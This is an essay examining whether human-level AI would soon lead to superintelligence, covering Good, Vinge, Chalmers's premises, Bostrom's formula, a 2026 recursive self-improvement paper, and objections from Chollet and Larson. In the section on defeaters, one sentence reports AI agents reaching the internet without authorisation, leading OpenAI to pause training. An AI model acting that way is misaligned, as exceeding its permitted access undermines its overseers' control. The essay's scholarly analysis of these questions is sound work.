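# Does human-level AI give good grounds for predicting superintelligence?

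## The prediction, the objection and what "human-level" means

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all of it. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have predicted that soon after machines match us, they will design better machines, and each generation will build a better one faster, until the result is a superintelligence whose powers we cannot imagine. This rapid rise is usually called an intelligence explosion. One objection is that human-level intelligence already exists, in billions of people, and has not produced superintelligence.

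Both the prediction and the objection depend on what "human-level" means. People use the phrase in several senses, and much of the disagreement seems to come from switching between them.

### From Good to the AI companies

As early as 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, proposed a mechanism by which this could happen.

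Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that the date would be 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, people would still have very useful devices for retrieving information and translating languages.

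The widely quoted passage came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and that people would never need to invent anything else. His argument starts from a machine that already beats the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, not from one that merely equals people.

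Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, did take that extra step. In a short opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, partly reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own and that the world would then pass beyond our understanding. He later recalled that it had occurred to him on a panel in 1982 that a human-equivalent intelligence would make things very different very soon, because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated the move from equality to superiority as close to automatic. He wrote that most of the controversy was over whether machines can equal people at all, and that if they can, there is "little doubt that beings more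 intelligent can be constructed shortly thereafter". He made this remark in a parenthesis and did not argue for it there.

For years, superintelligence was discussed mostly outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. Chalmers (2010) regretted this in *The Singularity*, where he examined the argument philosophically. AI companies have since taken it up. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) names Meta and OpenAI as companies whose declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly another name for human-level AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces such talk back to Vinge and Good, and doubts it. The companies now prefer the term recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI does the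 research that produces more capable AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that believers see one sign of this loop in Anthropic's May 2026 statement that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged.

Some early forecasts have already failed, including Good's for 1978, his later forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right. The failures are a reason to doubt these writers' judgment of when machines would catch up with people, but they are weak evidence about what happens after that.

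### Four claims in one prediction

The prediction bundles together four claims:

1. Machines will match us.
2. They will then surpass us.
3. This will happen quickly.
4. The result will have powers we cannot imagine.

Someone can accept any of these and reject the ones below it. If Good's ceiling exists, machines might do most of what ordinary people do but never overtake gifted ones. If there is no ceiling, AI might still need fifty years of ordinary engineering to clearly surpass the best scientists. And a superintelligence that arrived overnight might produce cures and proofs that people could understand. An editor's note at the end of Good's 1962 essay raised a related doubt, that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

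"Quickly" covers a wide range too. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a day or two, or a month or two, after the event. Chalmers uses separate premises for AI matching, passing and far exceeding human intelligence, and stipulates that "soon after" means within decades. A reader can therefore accept the prediction on Chalmers's timescale without accepting it on Vinge's.

Experts have given quite different answers about human-level AI and about what would follow it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups, taken in 2012 and 2013, in which 170 of the 549 people invited replied. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The poll then asked respondents to assume such a machine existed and say how soon another would greatly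 surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. The thirty-year median was 90% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. The poll is old, its response rate was low, and it measures opinion. Still, the answers show that a person can expect machines to match us and think a sudden leap afterwards unlikely.

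### An average person, the best expert or a whole workforce

Müller and Bostrom kept the phrase "human-level" out of their questionnaire because they found it elusive and expected it to put people off. One expert still objected that they could not tell what a "typical human" was. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "performs at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. This seems too strict for a forecast, because a forecaster can state which humans are meant. But forecasters choose different standards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists targets ranging from doing most economically valuable work to matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

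The argument changes a great deal depending on what "human-level" means. Suppose a laboratory with a thousand researchers trying to build better AI gets a human-level machine.

Suppose first that the machine is as capable as an average person. The average person cannot design a chip or a neural network, so neither can the machine, and Good's reasoning does not apply. The laboratory's staff may keep improving the machine, but then people are still doing the research.

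Now suppose an AI equals the best expert in every field. The laboratory has a system as good as its best researcher, with the expertise of the best chip designers and statisticians as well. That is worth a lot, but if each copy costs as much to run as fifty salaries, the laboratory can afford only a few, and research speeds up somewhat.

Finally, "human-level" could mean a whole research workforce at an affordable price, say a hundred thousand such experts for what the laboratory now spends on staff. The prediction then starts to look strong, but it is not yet secure, because all the experts may end up waiting for the same computers to run their experiments. Computing would then be a bottleneck, a slow input that limits the pace of the whole process.

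The claim that human-level AI will soon lead to superintelligence has almost no support if "human-level" means a machine that equals an average person, but it is fairly plausible if the term means a cheap workforce of expert-level AIs. Chalmers starts from the average human, so he has more to prove than if he had started from experts.

Requiring expert level in every field also blurs the line between human-level AI and superintelligence, because no human meets that standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) grants that a system with only expert-level ability across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. For full superintelligence, it requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The technology limit prevents these hypothetical experts from building a superintelligence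 to solve the problem for them.

### Why there may be no day of parity

AI systems don't reach any of these levels in every ability at once. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, far outplays every human at both but can't write a letter. Large language models can do much more, but their abilities are also uneven, partly because of how companies train them. Salvaggio describes a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, then trains it to produce more of the kind of text that led to correct answers. This method works well for programming and mathematics, and AI systems have now proved conjectures that defeated generations of mathematicians, but it is poorly suited to teaching a model to decide which questions are worth asking.

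Salvaggio points to an experiment from the summer of 2026 that shows the gap. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the papers' authors graded what the agents produced. The agents could engineer an experiment, but they were poor at recognising when an approach had failed and they should start again. The result applies to models from mid-2026, and gaps of this kind can close within months, though others will probably remain when this one closes.

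Human ability is uneven in its own way. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are truly general, and *The Relativity of AGI* describes human competence as an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. Evolution and culture produced our mix of strengths, while training data and checkable rewards produce the machine's, so there's no reason to expect the two to match. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes a human-like system, which thinks by processes comparable to ours, from a human-level system, which does as well as we do by whatever means. A machine that reaches human level by unfamiliar means will probably acquire its abilities in an unfamiliar order.

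AI may therefore never equal people at everything at the same time. By the time its weakest ability reaches that of an average person, others may have been beyond the best experts for years. This makes "soon after human level" hard to date. Recursive self-improvement needs only the abilities used in AI research, so it could begin well before AI matches people at everything else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, expects that order. In November 2026 he predicted that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. But one lagging ability, such as judgment about which experiments to run, could also delay self-improvement while the rest of the system is superhuman.

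### Faster, more numerous or better

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far cleverer than the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Chalmers's definition is stricter, requiring a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

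In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* Bostrom distinguished three forms, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at work that splits into parts.
- A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

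The notes illustrate the difference between speed and numbers with the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Neither speed nor numbers may help when a task is beyond the kind of mind in question. Vinge made this point in 1993, suggesting that a dog's mind run at very high speed might not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life.

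Human-level AI leads to some of these forms more directly than to others. Speed requires only faster hardware. Bostrom observed in 1998 that if processors double in speed every eighteen months, a human-level program will think twice as fast after eighteen months even if nobody improves the software. At that rate it would run about a thousand times faster after fifteen years. Copying the program gives the collective form, if the price is low enough. The quality form requires someone or something to discover how to build a better kind of mind, and the definition of human-level AI doesn't guarantee that discovery. Yet claims about unimaginable powers seem to depend most on quality. Bostrom answers that each form could eventually create the others, so all three can indirectly reach the same results. He may well be right, but this is a further claim about how much research can achieve. Chalmers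 assumes that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence.

### Four positions

Vinge, Bostrom, Good and, more cautiously, Chalmers argue that human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence, because machines would take over designing machines. Others object that billions of human-level intelligences already exist and have not produced a superintelligence, so reaching human level is not by itself grounds for expecting one. A third view is that intelligence is not a single scale, so there is no one human level for a machine to reach and then pass. Still others expect AI to pass human level but not to improve explosively, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns (each improvement tends to take more research than the last) will slow progress.

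## The case that human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence

Vinge stated the step from human-level to superhuman AI only in a parenthesis. Chalmers argued for it by splitting the prediction into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise they reject.

### Three premises and their timescales

Chalmers writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are:

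1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but chooses decades to be conservative. Someone who accepts his whole argument could therefore expect human-level AI in 2030, AI+ in 2050 and superintelligence in 2080.

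Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war and a shortage of energy or money. People or machines might also decide not to build a successor, or to prevent others from building one. Chalmers considers such decisions the most likely defeaters. There has been at least one instance of this. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its AI agents had reached the internet without authorisation. But the economic incentives favour building superhuman AI. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) puts its economic value at the scale of the global labour market or above.

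The condition makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. Chalmers admits in a footnote that a lack of resources might prevent a system from using its ability or mean that it never had it. If a shortage of computing power counts as a defeater, his argument could be sound even if superintelligence did not appear for a very long time.

He supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. He also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. The other two premises predict what happens after machines match us.

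### Extending the method

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If such a method produces human-level AI, he reasons, people will soon extend it and get AI+. He thinks only the claim that the method will be extendible needs an argument. Almost every program written so far has turned out to be improvable, and developers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Brain emulation, like biological reproduction, is an exception, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers expects that emulated brains would still help people find an extendible method.

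This part of his case is stronger now than in 2010, because today's leading systems come from machine learning, which companies have extended year after year. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, multiplies three yearly trends: computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Together they increase effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, roughly tenfold a year. If the trends continued for three years after AI reached human level, developers would have about a thousand times as much effective compute, even without the AI's help.

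It is unclear how much that would increase AI's intelligence. The DeepMind researchers leave open whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute or whether each equal gain requires multiplying effective compute again. In the second case, progress would be slow.

Chalmers argues that the method will be extendible, but he also assumes that it will extend far enough to produce AI+. By his definition, an extendible method gives systems more intelligent than the first human-level AI, which may be only as intelligent as an average person. AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent human. Chalmers says that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough, but the difference in intelligence between an average person and Newton may not be small.

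### Why progress should not stop at human level

An opponent could reply that humans are already close to the limit of possible intelligence, or that higher levels are possible but we are not clever enough to build machines that reach them. Chalmers finds both ideas implausible, because it would be quite a coincidence if either limit fell at about the human level.

Chalmers replies to the first that there was no reason for evolution to stop near an upper bound on intelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, a critic, conceded that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers answered that it would be just as surprising if the minimum were close to the maximum. Our ancestors presumably built civilisations fairly soon after they became clever enough, which would put us near the bottom of the range of minds that can build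 them.

AI Impacts adds that human brains developed under limits on energy use and the size of a baby's head, neither of which applies to a computer. At some tasks, people already do about as well as possible. They can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine will ever be much better at choosing lunch from a menu, though it may be faster or cheaper. But people had not reached that limit at Go, and they probably haven't in most scientific work. The DeepMind researchers also think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together.

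Progress could still slow around human level because language models have learned largely from text that people wrote and from experts' demonstrations. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to a superhuman system. They also cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around these limits with reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. In biology, the feedback may have to come from laboratory experiments, which are slower and more expensive. AI might therefore far surpass people in some subjects while staying near expert level in others for years.

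On the whole, this is the best-supported part of the case. It gives good reason to expect that machines that match us will eventually surpass us. But it gives almost no indication of how long that would take, so a forecast of superintelligence within years depends on the arguments about feedback.

### The proportionality thesis

For the amplification premise Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ AI1 and its creator AI0. AI0 may be a team of people. Let δ (delta) be the amount by which AI1 is more intelligent than AI0. Each later system, AI2, AI3 and so on, has to be the work of the one before it and exceed it by at least δ. The induction then runs as follows:

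1. AI0 was able to create AI1, which is more intelligent than AI0 by δ.
2. If one system is more intelligent than another by δ, it can create systems that are more intelligent, by at least δ, than any the other can create.
3. So AI1 can create AI2, and absent defeaters it will.
4. By the same reasoning AI2 creates AI3, and any AIn creates AIn+1.
5. Enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence.

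The second line is the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Most of the other lines are definitions or logical steps. The last line needs a sensible scale for measuring intelligence, because many tiny gains might never add up to a large one. Chalmers therefore treats δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times.

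Suppose a human-designed machine, AI0, designs AI1, which is 10% more intelligent. If the thesis holds, each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and AI49 is over a hundred times as intelligent as AI0. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, each machine still designs a better one, and the sequence can continue forever, but no machine in it is more than about 21% more intelligent than AI0.

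McDermott objected that shrinking gains would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this because every step must be at least δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether any real sequence of machines would fit the definitions. Chalmers knows this, since he calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and was disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on his article focused on it.

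He does offer some support for the thesis. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human is fairly small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. He also points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, not all possible minds, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

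The Turing example seems weak to me as evidence for the thesis, one might say, but it is not worthless.

The example of Turing suggests that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. But the thesis requires the designed system to be a better designer than its creator, and Turing's computers were not better than Turing at designing computers.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this. Chalmers argues that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. AI design may well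 be different, because a designer can change a machine's architecture, while a teacher can't change the architecture of a pupil's brain. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that argument can't establish an intelligence explosion without evidence about how hard AI is to improve.

### The speed argument

A separate argument relies on faster hardware alone, without any gain in intelligence. Chalmers traces it to a 1985 article by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

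Suppose it takes two years of work to double the speed of computers. Human-level AIs take over the work, and two years later they have doubled their own speed. Two years' worth of thinking now takes them one calendar year, so the next doubling arrives after one year, the one after that after six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year.

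Machines cannot keep getting faster forever, because relativity limits how fast signals can travel and quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given amount of energy can change state. Chalmers notes that even in a universe without either limit, a finite supply of energy would end the speedups. He claims only that human brains are probably nowhere near these limits, so machines could become far faster than brains before the speedups stopped.

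Chip manufacturing would probably limit the speedup much sooner. In the series, the tenth doubling takes less than a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes, including the time to make the new chips. Chan and colleagues observe that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. If making each generation of chips took a year, however fast the designers thought, the time per doubling would shrink towards one year instead of zero. Speed would then double about once a year, which is fast but not explosive.

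Solomonoff's arithmetic is sound, but his argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took 50% more work than the last, the cycles would last 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, adding up to eight years. If each took twice as much work as the last, every cycle would last two years, because the AIs' extra speed would only offset the extra work.

If software improvements stopped soon after human level, large numbers of very fast AIs might still do in a second what took the Manhattan Project years. Chalmers argues that such a system would come close to superintelligence even if no single mind in it were much more intelligent than the best humans.

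### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question of pace into a single formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It includes work by the team that owns the system, by everyone else in the field, and by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much design effort a given improvement requires. It is low when finding one missing idea or buying more computers would produce a large gain, and high when the easy improvements are gone.

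Bostrom illustrates the formula with a system whose capacity doubles every eighteen months while people apply constant effort. Since the same effort produces ever larger absolute gains, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity. If *I* is the system's capacity and *c* is the constant outside effort, then in suitable units d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. When the system also starts to work on itself, with effort proportional to its capacity, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

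When the system contributes as much as all the people together, total effort is twice what it was, and the next doubling of capacity takes about 7.5 months instead of eighteen. The two after that take under five months and under three. Capacity grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months from that point, and at eighteen months the equation gives infinity.

The formula itself is hard to dispute, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort a gain requires. The explosive forecast comes from the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. Suppose the AI does all the design work. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, at a steady percentage rate. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same absolute amount each year, and there is no explosion.

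The assumption of constant human effort is doubtful too. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate. If growing effort produced the eighteen-month doublings, recalcitrance fell more slowly than Bostrom's illustration requires, or did not fall at all. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises similar doubts about sustained accelerating growth.

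### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues have since made the case with data, in a paper published on 28 September 2026. The paper has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are also co-authors. Stan reports that they wrote in a personal capacity.

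They start from AI that can do AI research, even if it doesn't match people at everything else, and they concentrate on software. An improved program can start work on the next one almost at once, so factory delays don't weaken their argument as they do Solomonoff's. They argue that AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. They note that AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies.

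Their estimate of the workforce depends heavily on the cost of running an AI. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that a person would be given up to eight hours to do. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would amount to about 20 million researcher-days of work per day. Allowing for error, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

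Whether such a workforce would set off an intelligence explosion depends largely on the returns parameter, *r*, which is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down from diminishing returns when *r* is below 1. In effect, *r* quantifies the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers could only defend by example.

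Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about seventeen months. If the pattern never broke, progress would reach infinity after about nineteen months, as it also does in Yudkowsky's series, where each cycle takes 50% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues treat this as a point where the model breaks down, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

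The estimates of *r* are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more computers. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks in computing power and data. The authors call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

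Chan and colleagues are more cautious than Good, who wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They claim only that there is a coherent route to one and that it is consistent with the evidence so far. They want governments to prepare because the stakes are high, which would be reasonable even if an explosion were fairly unlikely. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research.

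### What researchers expect

Academics were already divided when Chalmers's article appeared. Of the 26 commentaries on it, Chalmers counted about four as wholeheartedly in favour of the prediction, another eleven or so as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholly sceptical. People who agree to write about a singularity are not a representative sample of academics, and several of the commentaries dealt mainly with other subjects, such as consciousness.

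Müller and Bostrom asked about the gap directly. Their respondents gave a median probability of 75% to superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, which fits Chalmers's "within decades" well but gives little support to a leap within months. Their poll is now more than a decade old, and newer surveys cover the approach to human level more than what comes after. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. By May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes, already within the range of the median predictions. Forecasters who are surprised by the pace before human level may also misjudge the pace afterwards, in either direction.

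METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, worked with the same institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how much AI might accelerate progress. METR described significant disagreement over what measurements of AI's research ability imply. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also finds no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off as AI does more of the research. It warns that new data may not settle the question, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works can fit the same data to their own view.

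## The objection that human intelligence already exists and has not produced superintelligence

One objection to the prediction needs no data about AI research, only a fact that everyone accepts:

1. If human-level intelligence were enough to produce superintelligence quickly, humans would have produced it.
2. Humans have not produced it.
3. So human-level intelligence is not enough to produce superintelligence quickly.

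The argument is valid and its second premise is true, so any weakness lies in the word "enough" in the first premise. It could mean that human-level intelligence is enough on its own, or that it is enough when it has computers, colleagues and a body of research to build on. Our species is about 200,000 years old and has had programmable computers for about eighty years. If people need computers to build a superintelligence, we should expect them not to have built one before then.

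Sceptics have raised versions of this objection about individual people, humanity as a whole, and the idea that human level is a turning point. These versions have different weaknesses.

### A single brain

François Chollet, the software engineer who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, put forward the best-known version of this objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. If one person could do it in one lifetime, he argued, "over billions of trials, it would have already occurred" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*).

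Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The longer passages make clear that Chollet thinks superhuman AI is possible. He expects civilisation as a whole to create it, through the work of countless people using books, computers and mathematics. He argues that a superhuman AI would then be one more contributor to that civilisation, and could no more design its own successor than any of us can. He expects progress to continue at roughly its old pace.

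This last step is weak, because a more capable system might do alone what a brain like ours cannot. Yudkowsky restates the premise as a general rule that if human civilisation has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further with it. Chess and Go are counterexamples. Go players had built up a vast store of knowledge from past games, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days by learning only from games against itself. Yudkowsky asks what makes building AI different from winning at Go.

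AlphaGo Zero refutes the general rule, but it is poor evidence that one AI could take over the work of a research field. A Go program can play millions of games in a few days and learns at once who won each of them, while AI research depends on experiments that use a lot of computing power and whose results can be hard to interpret. And people at DeepMind designed AlphaGo Zero, which did not itself design a better Go program.

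Chollet also argues that if power grew in proportion to intelligence, the people with the highest IQs would already be solving the great outstanding problems, and they are not. By his count, about 50,000 people alive today have an IQ of 170 or more, and he doubts that many of them will solve a problem a tenth as important as the structure of DNA. James Watson, who helped discover that structure, reported an IQ of 124.

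In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that these people all have brains of much the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so we can infer little from the differences between people about what much larger differences would do. Humans have walked on the Moon, while even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. Yudkowsky also argues that John von Neumann might have been exactly as impressive in a world where a mind with a brain a hundred times the size of his, thinking a million times faster, could achieve extraordinary things. We therefore can't tell from his career whether we live in such a world.

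Yudkowsky seems right about this, but the chimpanzee comparison supports only part of his case. It is good evidence that greater intelligence can bring much greater powers. But evolution produced the difference between chimpanzees and us over millions of years, without any designer, so the comparison gives no evidence that an intelligent being can design a more intelligent one, which is the step Chollet denies.

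The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay when he read it in December 2017. He accepted that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals have changed history. But he argued that *Homo sapiens* as a whole has made a good deal of progress, so simulating even average people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would speed up scientific discovery. Chollet holds that science advances at a steady pace, but Barak thinks it has accelerated, because scientists use their results to get more results. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers, and physicists now run simulations on them. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that science had recently advanced at a steady pace, but blamed bureaucracy.

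Barak expected the acceleration to come from people continuing to use their tools to build better tools, not from simulated geniuses. One can therefore reject Chollet's argument without expecting a sudden leap. In the podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet grants that recursive self-improvement is real but argues that bottlenecks explain why it doesn't usually lead to an explosion. That argument doesn't depend on what any single brain has failed to do.

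### The whole species

The computer scientist Erik Larson applies the objection to humanity as a whole in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He writes that people have never in history constructed more intelligent versions of themselves, and that biology offers no example of any other intelligent thing doing so. He is responding to Good, whose logic, he argues, implies that we ought to be able to design something better than a human, since "we already have 'human-level' intelligence—we're human".

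Larson makes this point with a story. Alice, an AI scientist, hopes to start an intelligence explosion by building a machine as intelligent as her dull neighbour Bob. She enables it to play flawless chess and search the web, then realises that Bob could not design a smarter version of himself, so a machine only as intelligent as Bob couldn't either. She tries again with Hugh Alexander, a chess champion who broke codes at Bletchley Park, as a step towards a machine as intelligent as Turing, but this fails too. Larson thinks that even Turing could not have measured or explained his own capacity for original thought, so he could not have designed a better one.

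Larson is right about Bob, since an average person cannot do AI research. His point about Turing depends on the further assumption that people must understand how their own brains think before they can build a smarter one.

Turing (1950) had already proposed a way around this, which was to build a simple machine, comparable to a child's mind, and then educate it. He expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Machine learning now works much like this. Developers choose a network's structure, its data and what to reward, and they usually cannot explain in detail how the trained system reaches its answers. Larson could say at the time that Bob was "worlds ahead" of the best AI systems because Bob could read a newspaper and hold a conversation. AI systems can now do both, and developers built them without first working out how Bob does either.

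Larson also cites von Neumann, who remarked in a 1948 talk that whatever builds something must be more complicated than the thing it builds. Larson treats this as a rejection of self-improving machines, years before Good proposed them. But von Neumann was describing one of two opposite impressions. The other came from living things, whose descendants have grown more complex over time. To reconcile them, he proposed a critical level of complexity. Below it, machines can build only simpler machines, while above it they can build machines more complex than themselves. This is close to the opposite of the view Larson attributes to him. It doesn't establish Good's view either, because von Neumann's machines follow instructions, and something still has to write the longer instructions that a more complex product needs.

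Larson's objection also does not apply to what Good wrote in 1965. Good's ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at designing machines, so the human failure to build a better mind is not a counterexample. That failure does count against Vinge, who started from machines that only equal humans in intelligence.

### Why "nobody has done it yet" is weak evidence

A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* complained that Chollet's reasoning is "a fully general argument against any unsolved problem ever being solved". The same reasoning would have ruled out every invention before somebody made it. By 1900, billions of people had lived and died without building an aeroplane that could carry them under its own power, but the Wright brothers flew one three years later.

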